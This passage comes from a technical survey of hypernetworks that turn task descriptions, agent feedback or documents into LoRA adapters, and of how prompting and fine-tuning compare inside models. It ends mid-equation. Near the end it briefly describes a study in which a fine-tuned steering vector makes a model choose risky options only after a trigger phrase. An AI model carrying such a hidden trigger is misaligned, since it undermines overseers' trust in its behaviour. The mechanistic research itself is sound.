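Giving the hypernetwork the wrong description directly tests whether its output depends on the text. Charakorn and colleagues ran this test on the hypernetworks trained by reconstruction, using the nine benchmarks whose adapters those hypernetworks had learned to copy. Mistral averages 57.8% on these benchmarks without an adapter.

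| Description given to the hypernetwork | Largest version | Average of three versions |
|---|---|---|
| From training, for the right task | 73.3 | 73.3 |
| New wording, for the right task | 73.6 | 72.2 |
| For a different task | 49.1 | 51.4 |
| Random strings | 68.2 | 63.5 |

Rewording the task description barely changes performance, but a description of a different task makes the model perform worse than it does with no adapter. The hypernetwork therefore uses the description to choose between adapters. However, with nonsense such as "dogs;cats;bananas;", the largest version still gets about two thirds of the improvement it gets from the right description. Even a meaningless input produces some combination of the nine adapters, and that combination evidently helps on many of the benchmarks.

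These hypernetworks only had to find the right one among nine known adapters. Charakorn and colleagues did not report the same test for the version trained on the task loss, which is the one that generalises. For that version they give a single example, which can't show how often the description affects the answer. In this problem, about the number of sheep in three cities, the base model finds the right number for each city but adds them up to 240 instead of 260. With an adapter generated from the description "solve this task please", it makes the same mistake. With adapters generated from two fuller descriptions, one about mathematical reasoning and one about programming skill, it answers 260 both times but sets out the working differently.

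### Generating an adapter from unlabelled questions

*Drag-and-Drop LLMs* (Liang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the description with a batch of questions from the new task, without answers. A text encoder embeds the questions, and a convolutional network turns the embeddings into LoRA weights. Liang and colleagues trained this network by reconstruction, the method that generalised poorly in Text-to-LoRA. But they saved many checkpoints of each adapter and paired them with different batches of questions from the same dataset, so the network had more than one target per dataset.

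One experiment used seven common-sense datasets, holding out one at a time and training the network on adapters for the others. On the held-out dataset, the generated adapters were on average 21 points more accurate than the adapters used for training. Generated adapters also raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K from 42.9% to 66.3%.

The training adapters are a weak baseline because they were made for other datasets. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, they averaged 13.5%, far below guessing, so they probably often failed to answer in the expected form. The generated adapter reached 44.9%, a large improvement but still no better than guessing. On PIQA, another test with two options, it reached 87.9%, so it can do more than correct the format.

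When Liang and colleagues also included the answers with the questions, accuracy on the science benchmark ARC-Challenge fell from 51.6% to 27.0%. They suggest that the answers, which are letters from A to D, make different datasets look more alike to the encoder. This fits a generator that uses the text to recognise the kind of dataset. If the generator instead learned the task from worked examples, as a model can in context, including the answers should have helped.

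### Updating an agent from verbal feedback

More recent systems generate adapters for agents, which are language models that take actions over many steps. *LatentSkill* (2026) and *Parametric Skills* (2026) convert written instructions into adapters. *vSFT* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does the same with feedback on an agent's mistakes, and its experiments allow a closer comparison with prompting.

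The agent, the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B, tries a task, such as putting a clean tomato in a microwave in ALFWorld, a text simulation of a household. If it fails, a supervisor model, which can be a second copy of Qwen3-4B, writes down what went wrong and what to do instead. A hypernetwork turns this feedback, together with the agent's general instructions and a few examples, into a rank-8 adapter for the last matrix of each MLP. The agent then tries again with the adapter and without any of that text in its prompt. After each failure, a new adapter replaces the old one, up to a limit of ten attempts.

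Wen and colleagues trained their hypernetwork on a target closer to a prompt's effect than the one in Text-to-LoRA. They ran agents with the instructions, examples and feedback in the prompt, kept the successful attempts, and trained the hypernetwork to make the agent choose the same actions without that text. Because they dropped the failures, the hypernetwork learned to imitate only the prompted agent's successful attempts.

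The adapters did better than Reflexion, an earlier method that puts the feedback in the prompt. Reflexion succeeded on 78.8% of ALFWorld tasks, averaged over two test sets, while vSFT reached 92.7%. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, Reflexion succeeded on 30.8% of tasks and vSFT on 49.0%. Training on the environment doesn't fully explain the difference, since ordinary fine-tuning followed by feedback in the prompt reached 83.1% on ALFWorld. For tasks that both methods had failed at first, Wen and colleagues also gave the hypernetwork the same reflections that Reflexion puts in the prompt, and the adapters still led to more successes.

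The first attempt offers an even simpler comparison, because there is no feedback yet and both agents depend on general instructions and examples. The prompted agent succeeded on 57.2% of tasks and the adapted agent on 64.7%. The averages are fairly close, but they conceal large differences between types of task:

| First attempt | Prompted agent, test sets 1 and 2 | Adapted agent, test sets 1 and 2 |
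|---|---|---|
| Heating an object | 62.5%, 43.5% | 93.8%, 91.3% |
| Moving two objects | 50.0%, 47.1% | 16.7%, 17.7% |

The categories are small, but the pattern is the same in both test sets. The adapter makes the agent much better at one kind of task and much worse at another, so it does not reproduce the effect of the prompt.

Much of the adapter's effect comes from the hypernetwork's training. Wen and colleagues started from the pretrained hypernetwork of Doc-to-LoRA, which converts documents into adapters. Without further training on agent tasks, the success rate was close to zero. Merging the adapters for one set of tasks into a single adapter also improved first attempts on another set, much more than a summary of the feedback in the prompt did. The adapters therefore contain something useful for household tasks in general, but it is unclear how much of that comes from the feedback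 and how much from training. Wen and colleagues don't report a control with feedback about an unrelated task, which would help to separate the two.

One result suggests that the hypernetwork learned more than household skills. After it was trained only on ALFWorld, Qwen3-4B was better at producing data in a prescribed format with the hypernetwork's adapters than with the requirements in the prompt. ALFWorld's instructions also impose strict rules on output, so a general tendency to follow format rules may have transferred.

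### Following a description or recognising a task

An adapter that reproduced a description's effect would give about the same score as putting the description in the prompt. A higher score helps users but is evidence against equivalence. On BoolQ, putting a task description in the prompt lowered Mistral's accuracy from 71.6% to 67.6%, while adapters generated from the same kind of description raised it to 85.0%.

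The hypernetwork may instead identify the kind of task described and then select or blend skills learned in training. Some systems, such as *MoEGen* (2026), are designed to do this. MoEGen's router picks a few learned codes for each input to guide adapter generation. Text-to-LoRA has no router, but its 64-number task vector could play a similar role. In *Latent Merger*, Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) found that adapters from two document-conditioned generators resemble one another far more than directly fine-tuned adapters do. If the same is true of Text-to-LoRA, which they did not test, its adapters may share a large component that hardly depends on the description.

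The programming benchmarks are some evidence against pure selection, because none of the training tasks involved writing code. On MBPP, a set of short Python problems, the generated adapter scored 51.9%, compared with 48.1% for the multi-task adapter and 41.6% for the description in the prompt. But on HumanEval, the other programming benchmark, all three scored between 39.0% and 39.6%.

A description containing an arbitrary new rule would separate the two explanations better. For example, one description could define the correct answer as "blue" if a passage supports a claim and "green" if it doesn't, and a second could swap the colours. A capable base model should swap its answers when given these descriptions in its prompt. If the adapters reproduce the descriptions' effects, the adapted model will do the same. If the hypernetwork only recognises a familiar task, both descriptions should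 produce nearly the same adapter, and the answers will not swap. Asking for wrong answers would be a poor test, because several training tasks already do that.

The comparison between the model with the generated adapter and the prompted model should cover individual answers, including the prompted model's mistakes, as well as average scores. Experimenters would also need to know how often the prompted model agrees with the multi-task adapter and with the best blend of adapters for known tasks. The generated adapter's agreement with the prompted model would suggest that it has the same effect as the description in the prompt only if it exceeded both of those rates.

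## Networks that write an adapter from a document

A document is a stricter test for a hypernetwork than a task description, because a model may already be good at school maths problems but can't have learned an invented name or date from its training. Three systems, Doc-to-LoRA, SHINE and CLIK, convert a document into a LoRA adapter in a single forward pass, and a frozen model with that adapter then answers questions without the text. Doc-to-LoRA and CLIK train their hypernetworks to match a model that has the document in its prompt, whereas Text-to-LoRA trains on correct answers.

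### From a document to an adapter

In Doc-to-LoRA, the frozen model first reads the document and produces one vector per token at every layer. The number of vectors grows with the document, but an adapter has a fixed size, so Charakorn and colleagues use a small attention module with eight learned query vectors that don't depend on the document. Each query collects information through eight rounds of attention to all the token vectors that enter a given layer. This produces eight latents per layer, each a vector of 512 numbers.

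A linear map then turns latent $i$ into one column vector $b_i$ and one row vector $a_i^T$, so that the update for a layer is

$$\Delta W = \alpha\,BA = \alpha\sum_{i=1}^{8} b_i\,a_i^T,$$

where $\alpha$ is a learned scale. Each latent thus supplies one outer product, and the adapter has rank 8. All layers share the attention module, but each has its own linear map. The adapter changes only the last matrix of each MLP. For Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, it consists of about 2.4 million numbers, and the hypernetwork that produces them has 309 million weights.

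For a long document, the hypernetwork processes one chunk at a time and stacks the resulting factors, which is the same as adding the chunks' updates:

$$\Delta W = \sum_{k=1}^{K} B^{(k)}A^{(k)}.$$

Four chunks can therefore give an update of rank 32. The hypernetwork processes each chunk separately, so if a question requires facts from two chunks, the base model has to combine those facts when it answers.

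### Training on the prompted model's probabilities

The training loss compares two runs of the same frozen model on a question $x$. One run has the document $c$ in the prompt, and the other has only the adapter $H(c)$. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions,

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{W_0}(y\mid x, c)\ \|\ p_{W_0+H(c)}(y\mid x)\big).$$

For a single token, the distillation loss is the sum of $p\ln(p/q)$ over the possible next tokens, where $p$ is the prompted model's probability for a token and $q$ is the adapted model's. If the prompted model gives "north" a probability of 0.9 and "south" 0.1, and the adapted model gives each 0.5, the loss is about 0.37. It reaches zero only if the adapted model also gives 0.9 and 0.1. If "north" is correct, training on the correct answer alone would instead push its probability towards one. The distillation loss trains the adapter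 to match the prompted model's outputs, including its uncertainty and mistakes, rather than to be accurate.

Charakorn and colleagues trained their hypernetwork on about 3.2 million texts, most of them from a collection of educational web pages. The texts averaged 277 tokens, and the longest had 2,344. A larger model wrote ten questions about each web text, and the target model answered them with the text in its prompt. To save space, the researchers stored only the 16 highest logits for each answer token. Training took about five days on eight GPUs, and each new target model needs its own hypernetwork.

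They also trained a version on the sampled answers alone, without the prompted model's probabilities. Halfway through training, it reached 76.3% of the full-context score on SQuAD, compared with 81.9% for the version with the distillation loss.

### Finding one number in a long text

Charakorn and colleagues first tested the design by hiding a four-digit "magic number" in filler text and asking the model for it. The training texts had at most 256 tokens, in up to eight chunks. At test time, the adapted model answered almost perfectly for texts of up to about 40,000 tokens, in 40 chunks, although Gemma 2's context window holds only about 8,000. For a text of 128,000 tokens, the unmodified model needed more than 12 gigabytes of extra memory to answer, while the adapted model needed less than 50 megabytes regardless of the text's length.

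The adapter has to store very little in this test. The training question was the same as the test question, so the hypernetwork could ignore everything except the number, and four digits are only about 13 bits of information. The researchers also trained this simplified version on the correct number instead of with the distillation loss. The result is good evidence for the chunking method, since the update from one chunk still worked after 39 updates from filler were added to it, but it provides little evidence of how much of an ordinary document an adapter can hold.

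### Questions about real documents

SQuAD is a better test because the hypernetwork isn't given the questions in advance. Charakorn and colleagues measured recall, the share of words in the reference answer that also appeared in the model's answer. Recall was 88.6% with the passage in the prompt, 74.0% with the generated adapter and 18.5% with neither.

They also distilled passages one at a time, training a separate rank-8 adapter for each on generated questions. On 100 SQuAD examples, the methods compared as follows:

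| Method | Share of full-context score | Time per passage |
|---|---|---|
| Doc-to-LoRA | 86.6% | 0.09 s |
| Distillation on 20 generated questions | 50.6% | 129 s |
| Distillation on 100 generated questions | 65.0% | 631 s |
| Distillation on the test question itself | 98.8% | 9 s |

The last row is an upper bound rather than a usable method, because it requires knowing the question in advance. The hypernetwork outperforms ordinary distillation, the procedure it is trained to approximate, at least when distillation uses up to 100 questions per passage. Charakorn and colleagues attribute this to the variety of questions the hypernetwork was trained on across millions of texts. They expect distillation to overtake it with hundreds or thousands of questions per passage, but that would take much longer.

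On documents of up to 32,000 tokens, far longer than any in training, the results depend heavily on the benchmark. The scores are again shares of what the model achieves with the document in its prompt, cut to fit where necessary:

| Method | 2WikiMultihopQA | MultiFieldQA | QASPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doc-to-LoRA | 85.7% | 48.1% | 53.4% |
| Distillation on 25 generated questions | 74.5% | 52.8% | 48.0% |
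| Distillation on the test question itself | 90.1% | 104.1% | 94.5% |

On QASPER, a set of questions about research papers, the adapter loses nearly half of the score. On MultiFieldQA, it does slightly worse than distillation. Its best result is on 2WikiMultihopQA, but models can answer many of those questions from memory, which makes the result less impressive. In *SHINE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that another model scored 27.8% on these questions without the documents, over half of the 48.7% it scored with them.

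The results also depend on the base model. With Mistral-7B, neither Doc-to-LoRA nor distillation did much better on long documents than a model that was not given the text. Charakorn and colleagues do not explain why.

The last row of the table suggests that the main difficulty is fitting answers to many unknown questions into one update, rather than the adapter's limited capacity. A rank-8 update to the same matrices can produce nearly all the right answers if it is trained for one known question. More capacity does help, though. An adapter of rank 16 raised Doc-to-LoRA's share of the full-context score on SQuAD from 81.4% to 89.6%.

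### Exchanging information between layers

Doc-to-LoRA computes each layer's update from the vectors that enter that layer, so, unlike a fine-tuning gradient, the update can't depend on later layers. Liu and colleagues designed SHINE to let information pass between layers in both directions. They append 148 memory tokens to the document, run the frozen model over the whole text with a separate trained adapter that helps it encode, and keep the memory tokens' vectors from every layer. A small transformer then exchanges information between these vectors, alternating between layers and tokens. SHINE cuts the transformer's output into pieces and uses them directly as the entries of a rank-8 adapter for the attention matrices as well as the MLPs.

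SHINE trains its hypernetwork without distillation. The hypernetwork first learned to produce adapters that let the model repeat a text, or complete it when the hypernetwork had seen only the first 70% to 90%. It then trained on questions with reference answers. On single SQuAD passages, Qwen3-8B scored 63.6% with SHINE's adapters, 86.8% with the passage in its prompt and 22.0% with neither. On 2WikiMultihopQA, it scored 60.2% with the adapters and 48.7% with the documents in its prompt. As with Text-to-LoRA, the higher score with adapters suggests that training contributed something the prompt did not, perhaps the expected style of answer.

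The repetition task comes closest to testing exact quotation. After 40% of this first stage, the default version reached a validation perplexity of 1.32, close to the minimum of 1. But perplexity measures how well a model predicts each token when given the correct text before it. A model that writes out a page by itself has to continue from its own mistakes, so a low perplexity doesn't guarantee a faithful copy.

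*Encode Once, Answer Many* (Zhong, Wu et al., 2026) presents CLIK, which combines an exchange of information between layers with the distillation loss. CLIK divides the adapter into blocks of entries. A transformer with a billion weights refines all the blocks together, using attention between layers, between blocks of the same layer, and from every block to the document. The adapters have rank 16 and change all three MLP matrices in each layer of Qwen3-4B. When Zhong and colleagues removed the attention between blocks but kept the transformer the same size, the average score over six benchmarks fell from 30.0% to 11.4%.

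They also retrained the other two systems on the same base model and texts, with adapters of the same shape. The table gives F1 scores, which combine recall with precision (the share of words in the answer that are correct). They instructed the model to output only the answer.

| Benchmark | No document | Doc-to-LoRA | SHINE | CLIK | Document in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 15.1 | 29.6 | 35.2 | 46.3 | 71.1 |
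| DROP | 7.6 | 7.8 | 10.4 | 14.3 | 37.1 |
| ROPES | 35.6 | 12.1 | 34.4 | 49.4 | 57.1 |
| HotpotQA | 20.7 | 15.3 | 22.2 | 28.7 | 65.2 |
| MuSiQue | 6.5 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 12.1 | 24.5 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 15.5 | 10.2 | 18.7 | 29.2 | 47.5 |

CLIK does best among the adapters in every test, but it still does much worse than having the document in the prompt. It closes 56% of the gap between no document and full context on SQuAD, and only 18% on HotpotQA, where the model has to combine facts from different passages.

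The retrained Doc-to-LoRA scores lower than a model with no document on four of the six benchmarks, mostly because it doesn't follow the instruction to answer briefly rather than because it loses the document's content. On SQuAD, its recall is 79.1%, close to CLIK's 81.7%, but its precision is 20.2%, against 39.4% for CLIK, because the model surrounds the answer with other text. On ROPES, its recall of 90.3% matches the prompted model's. The comparison somewhat disadvantages Doc-to-LoRA, because its original training placed the questions inside varied instructions, while Zhong and colleagues trained all three systems without any instruction about format. Still, these adapters often stopped the model from giving a short answer when asked to, which a document in the prompt doesn't do.

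In the same setting, Zhong and colleagues compared the time and memory required by an adapter and a KV cache. For a 2,048-token document, generating the adapter took 282 milliseconds with Doc-to-LoRA and 427 with CLIK, while reading the document into a KV cache took 182. After that, the first token of each answer arrived in about 3.5 milliseconds with an adapter and 3.7 with the stored cache, so adapters have almost no speed advantage over a system that keeps the cache. The adapter took up less memory, at 40.5 mebibytes compared with 288 for the cache. This advantage holds only for documents of more than 288 tokens, because a shorter document's cache is smaller than an adapter of this shape. Doc-to-LoRA's original adapters are much smaller than the ones in this comparison.

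### Invented facts and unrelated questions

Benchmark scores reflect both the document's content and what the model already knew. To separate the two, Zhong and colleagues wrote pairs of passages that differ in one made-up name or date and asked the same question about both. They also tested passages about fictional things and passages that contradict a well-known fact, such as the location of a famous landmark.

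| Percentage of answers | Document in the prompt | CLIK | SHINE | Doc-to-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right for the given version | 93.8 | 72.5 | 53.2 | 43.2 |
| Right for both versions | 88.6 | 56.3 | 34.9 | 22.8 |
| Right about fictional things | 91.4 | 67.4 | 54.6 | 44.9 |
| Following the altered fact | 84.7 | 56.1 | 39.0 | 37.9 |
| Following the well-known fact | 11.9 | 32.4 | 43.0 | 55.4 |

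These results are the clearest evidence that the adapters store specific facts from a document. The two passages in a pair are almost identical, and a model given neither answers correctly 0.4% of the time. The adapters almost never produced the value from the other version, so their errors come from missing facts rather than from mixing up the two versions. But when the document conflicts with the model's prior knowledge, a model with the adapter answers from that knowledge much more often than a model with the document in its prompt.

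Studies disagree on whether an adapter written from a document harms a model's answers to unrelated questions. Charakorn and colleagues gave their hypernetwork the single sentence "You are a useful assistant" and then asked SQuAD questions without the passages. The adapter lowered the model's score from 0.201 to 0.096. They suspect that the hypernetwork writes adapters as if every question will be about the document, because every training question was, and they propose adding irrelevant questions to the training data. In the comparison by Zhong and colleagues, models with any of the three kinds of adapter kept over 95% of their accuracy on general-knowledge questions. Part of the difference may come from scoring. The first test penalises extra words in the answer and the second measures accuracy, so a change in style could lower the first score without any loss of knowledge. The base models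 and the training data also differed.

Charakorn and colleagues also tried a more extreme departure from training, in which they converted the question into an adapter and left the passage in the prompt. The answers contained 58.7% of the reference words (recall), but only 4.4% of the words in the answers matched the reference (precision). Some of the sample answers do address the question, even though it wasn't in the prompt. However, a model that just repeated the passage would also have high recall and low precision, and they don't report how the model responds to the passage with no question.

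### Where in the adapter the facts are

Zhong and colleagues also exchanged parts of CLIK's adapters between documents. Each adapter for the last MLP matrix has the form $BA$, where the rows of $A$ determine which inputs it responds to and the columns of $B$ determine what it adds to the output. Using another document's $A$ lowered the SQuAD score from 46.3% to 44.9%, while using another document's $B$ lowered it to 8.1%. With another document's updates to the other two MLP matrices, the score was 40.5%.

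They warn that these swaps don't prove that $B$ stores the facts, because many pairs of factors give the same product and one document's $B$ may not fit another document's $A$. They therefore trained a version in which all documents share everything except $B$. It generates 1.5 million numbers per document instead of 21 million and averages 26.4%, compared with 30.0% for the full version. So most of what the adapter takes from a document fits into $B$, although the losses were larger on questions that combine several facts.

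This resembles the token patch, in which only the column factor depends on the context. The token patch takes its row factor from one query, but CLIK uses the same $A$ for every query and document, so training had to find input directions that work for all of them.

### Many facts and several documents

Liu and colleagues tested how well one adapter works for several documents at once by joining SQuAD passages until the text reached a given average length. The adapted model scored 53.4% at 512 tokens and 37.5% at about 2,000 tokens. With the same texts in its prompt, the model scored 85.9% and 84.9%.

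SHINE also has a version that reads long documents chunk by chunk. It recovered only about 20% of the gap in score between no document and full context on long HotpotQA texts and 16% on MuSiQue, but about 85% on QMSum, a meeting-summary task. These adapters seem to preserve the gist of a long text much better than its details, though a model that has not seen the meeting may score badly on QMSum partly because it writes nothing resembling a summary.

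Documents often arrive one at a time, so it would be useful to combine existing adapters. Yang and colleagues tested this with two, five and ten SQuAD passages, using one combined adapter to answer questions about all the passages. They tried adding the updates and averaging the latents from which the hypernetwork computes the factors. They also trained a small network, Latent Merger, to correct that average. The table gives F1 scores.

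| System and number of passages | Sum of the updates | Average of the latents | Latent Merger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doc-to-LoRA, 2 | 30.9 | 47.6 | 50.7 |
| Doc-to-LoRA, 5 | 22.9 | 25.2 | 29.8 |
| Doc-to-LoRA, 10 | 0.6 | 18.6 | 21.0 |
| SHINE, 2 | 12.2 | 45.4 | 50.2 |
| SHINE, 5 | 0.0 | 30.6 | 39.8 |
| SHINE, 10 | 0.0 | 23.5 | 30.2 |

With a separate adapter for each passage, Doc-to-LoRA scores 66.8 and SHINE 56.8. Every method scores lower as the number of passages grows. Even with Latent Merger, Doc-to-LoRA's score with ten passages is only about what Charakorn and colleagues measured for the same base model without the passages.

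The failure of addition is surprising, because Doc-to-LoRA adds the updates from the chunks of a long document in exactly this way. The geometry of the adapters offers a likely explanation. Yang and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.89 between SHINE's adapters for different passages and 0.14 between Doc-to-LoRA's. Suppose that each update is a shared part $S$ plus a part $D_i$ specific to document $i$. Then

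$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Delta W_i = N S + \sum_{i=1}^{N} D_i,\qquad \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Delta W_i = S + \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_i.$$

Summing the updates from $N$ documents makes the part they share $N$ times too strong, while averaging them shrinks each document's own part to $1/N$ of its size. If ten updates have equal length and a pairwise cosine of 0.89, their sum is about 9.5 times as long as one of them. If they were at right angles to each other, the sum would be only about 3.2 times as long. Lack of rank can't be the cause, since the sum of ten Doc-to-LoRA adapters keeps all 80 outer products.

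When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned adapters on the same passages, the adapters were nearly orthogonal to one another, with cosines of at most 0.025. They were also much smaller, with an average Frobenius norm of 5.6 after fine-tuning on the text of a passage and 3.5 after fine-tuning on questions about it, compared with 30.2 for a Doc-to-LoRA update. So a generated adapter doesn't approximate the weights that gradient descent would have found.

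Questions that need two documents are harder still. On such questions from 2WikiMultihopQA, averaging Doc-to-LoRA's latents and using the merger trained on SQuAD each gave 36% correct answers. A merger whose training included a teacher with both documents in its prompt answered 42% correctly.

### Averages and midpoints of scientific papers

Averaging works better when the aim is to describe what documents have in common. In *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas*, Mansuri, Zachariah and Kojaku (2026) use Doc-to-LoRA's latents as coordinates for physics papers. They average the latents of all papers in a subfield, turn the average into an adapter and prompt the adapted model to name the field. A panel of language models accepted 73.3% of the names for real subfields and none for random groups of papers.

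Because both factors are linear in the latents, averaging two papers' latents averages their factors. The resulting update is

$$\frac{B_1+B_2}{2}\cdot\frac{A_1+A_2}{2} = \frac14\big(B_1A_1 + B_2A_2 + B_1A_2 + B_2A_1\big).$$

In the last two terms, which belong to neither paper, an input that one paper's adapter would detect triggers what the other's would write. Linearity also means that halving the latents reduces the update to a quarter. This fits their finding that the model names an encyclopedia article's topic as "Citric acid cycle metabolism" with full-length latents and as "Cellular respiration" with shorter ones. Averaging the latents of widely differing papers also makes them shorter, so the resulting adapter is weak and the model gives a general name.

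Mansuri and colleagues also moved in small steps from one paper's latents to another's and asked for an abstract at each step. The abstracts gradually shifted from the first paper's subject to the second's. When they did the same with recipes, the midpoint between cacio e pepe and a Japanese noodle soup gave "Kake Udon with Creamy Parmesan Sauce", which included heavy cream, an ingredient in neither recipe. Averaging the latents produces a single new recipe, which may be useful for ideas but can't replace the two originals, whereas a model with both recipes in its prompt could still identify which one contains the cheese. The paper doesn't test how faithfully the adapters reproduce their documents and relies on the original evaluation instead.

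### What matching answers can establish

The distillation loss is an average over sampled documents and questions. If it were zero for every possible question, the adapter would be a static patch with exactly the prompt's effect on the output. In practice, the loss is small only on average, and only for the kinds of questions in the training data. An adapter that matches the prompted model on 99 questions and fails completely on the hundredth can still have a low average loss. That error rate may be acceptable when the prompt contains a set of facts, but not when it contains a safety instruction.

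The tests used documents and questions that were not in the hypernetworks' training data, so the hypernetworks could not have succeeded by memorising adapters. When Charakorn and colleagues removed all question-answering datasets from the training data, Doc-to-LoRA still reached 83.8% of the full-context score on SQuAD. The hypernetwork has learned a general method for approximating a prompt's effect.

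The loss compares only the two models' output probabilities, so it doesn't constrain how the adapted model produces them. The prompted model can look up a fact in the document's tokens, which the adapted model doesn't receive.

In another experiment, Charakorn and colleagues used the same hypernetwork design to generate keys and values for 20 artificial prefix tokens instead of a LoRA adapter. The model again answered almost perfectly on the magic-number task, for texts of up to about 8,000 tokens. In this version, the model's weights stay the same and attention retrieves the number from the prefix, whereas in the LoRA version the number comes from altered MLP weights. The two versions use different base models, but an observer could not tell from the correct answers alone which version had produced them.

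## Experiments that compare prompted and fine-tuned models internally

A prompted model and a fine-tuned model can give the same answers through different mechanisms. Researchers check for this by comparing the models' activations, the vectors that each layer computes. Similar activations are the weakest evidence of a shared mechanism. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) points out that cosine similarity measures geometry and not computation. A model can rotate a representation and still run the same algorithm on it, and a direction can stay the same without affecting the output. Evidence is stronger if a direction found with prompts also controls the effect of fine-tuning. The strongest evidence would be an intervention that disables the same components in both models and removes both effects.

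By these measures, prompting and fine-tuning overlap most for broad traits such as recklessness. When the prompt contains worked examples, the two differ in much of the network but become more similar near the output.

### Similar activations

*Personality Vector* (2025) compares Llama-3.1-8B with a personality instruction in its prompt to copies fine-tuned to have a personality. On the same questionnaire, the cosine between the two models' hidden states stayed above 0.90 at every layer. But both models start from the same weights and read the same questions, so much of each hidden state would be the same whatever the intervention. For example, if the unmodified state is $(10, 0)$, the prompt adds $(0, 1)$ and fine-tuning adds $(0, -1)$, the resulting states have a cosine of 99/101, or about 0.98, although the two changes are opposites. Dai and colleagues' comparison of attention weights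 had the same weakness.

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2025), in *IA2*, found much less similarity. They either put examples in the prompt of Qwen3 and Llama-3.2 models with 1 to 4 billion parameters or fine-tuned the models on the same examples until training converged, and compared the attention outputs at the answer tokens. The outputs were fairly similar near the first and last layers but not in the middle. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the two methods adapt the model through different mechanisms. However, some of the difference may arise simply because any long text before a question changes the attention outputs. Researchers could measure this effect by using an irrelevant prompt of the same length.

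In their second experiment, they trained rank-8 LoRA adapters on the attention matrices to minimise the squared difference from the prompted model's attention outputs, then fine-tuned them on the correct answers as usual. The final models stayed much closer to the prompted activations than models trained only on answers, so the difference between prompting and fine-tuning depends partly on the training objective. The two-step training also improved accuracy. With four examples from the film-review dataset SST2, Qwen3-4B classified 65.2% of reviews correctly after ordinary fine-tuning, 85.4% with the examples in its prompt and 90.4% after the two-step training.

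*The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Doimo, Serra and colleagues, 2024) compares how activations cluster in prompted and fine-tuned models. The researchers used 9,181 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects from the MMLU benchmark and six models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families. One version of each model had five examples in the prompt, and another had a LoRA adapter trained until its accuracy was about the same. At every layer, the researchers clustered the vectors at the last token of the prompt and scored how well the clusters matched the subjects and the answer letters, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match.

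In the early layers of Llama-3-8B, the clusters of activations matched the subjects with a score of 0.82 when the prompt contained five examples and less than 0.27 when it contained none. The fine-tuned model's early layers resembled those of the unmodified model. In the later layers, the fine-tuned model's clusters matched the answer letters with a score of about 0.25, while the prompted model's score was below 0.05. The two models reached similar accuracy even though their activations were organised differently.

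The experiment's design may partly explain the result for the early layers. The examples came from a set with exactly five questions per subject, so all the five-example prompts for a subject presumably contained the same text in varying order. That alone could bring their vectors closer together. The result for the later layers doesn't have this problem, but it depends on the model. In Llama-3-70B, the scores for answer letters were 0.35 to 0.40 with examples in the prompt and about 0.45 after fine-tuning. Doimo and colleagues suggest that the two methods converge as models become larger and more accurate.

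Prompting and fine-tuning can also differ in how much they change a model's representations. *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (2026) compares sets of six specialised models, made either by prompting or by fine-tuning. Fine-tuning moved the six models' representations 1.4 to 6.8 times further apart than prompting did. But the distance probably depends on the length and intensity of training, so the gap is weak evidence that the two methods work by different mechanisms.

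### A prompt's effect as one vector

In 2023, two groups showed that a compact activation can carry the effect of examples in a prompt. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) found that the model often behaves as if it had received only the query and a single "task vector" computed from the examples. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) describes the usual method. For a prompt with pairs of opposites, such as "hot → cold", researchers record the vector at the arrow in a chosen layer and average it over several such prompts. Adding the average to a run without examples can make the model produce opposites for new words.

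*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) also identifies the attention heads that supply this information. The method averages each head's output over many prompts for a task. It then runs the model on prompts with shuffled answers, which no longer demonstrate the task, and replaces one head's output with its average. If the correct answer becomes more probable, the head carries information about the task. Adding up the average outputs of the heads that raise this probability most gives a function vector. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports that this vector makes GPT-J and other large models perform the task even in an unrelated prompt.

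These experiments are better evidence than a cosine similarity because they change the model's activations and observe the result. They show that one vector can be enough to start a task, but not that every effect of the examples passes through it or that fine-tuning on the same examples would produce the same vector.

### Fine-tuning as a constant vector

Some LoRA adapters also act much like a single steering vector. A rank-one adapter $b\,a^T$ maps an input $z$ to $(a^T z)\,b$, so if $a^T z$ hardly varies, the adapter adds nearly the same vector for every input. An adapter of higher rank could add vectors in many directions, but it doesn't necessarily do so.

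In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) used rank-64 adapters on the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to study out-of-context reasoning, in which a model draws a conclusion from scattered training examples that never state it. For example, a model fine-tuned on distances between "City 12345" and other cities can name the hidden city. On most tasks, an adapter on a single layer did at least as well as adapters on all layers. The researchers recorded the vectors that a single-layer adapter added at 20 tokens of training text and at 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all pairs of these vectors had cosine similarities close to 1 or −1.

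Extracting this direction and adding it as a fixed vector also produced out-of-context reasoning, though less reliably than the adapter did. Fixed vectors trained from scratch matched or beat the adapters on these tasks. For the cities, however, Wang and colleagues added the vector only at the code name's tokens, so the shift was not the same at every token.

A fixed vector can produce conditional behaviour. In another task, a model had to choose risky options after a trigger phrase and safe ones otherwise. Adding the same vector at the last token every time was enough to produce this behaviour on new examples of the same kind. When the researchers restored the original query vectors at that token in all layers, the trigger stopped working. The added vector had apparently changed the queries so that the last token attended to the trigger phrase when the text contained it.

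Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, repeated the test on a larger scale, with 18 models of up to 27 billion parameters and 17 tasks, mostly multiple-choice questions and text classification. They split the vector that a LoRA update adds into a part that is the same for every input and a part that varies:

$$\Delta W z = \Delta W\mu + \Delta W(z-\mu),$$

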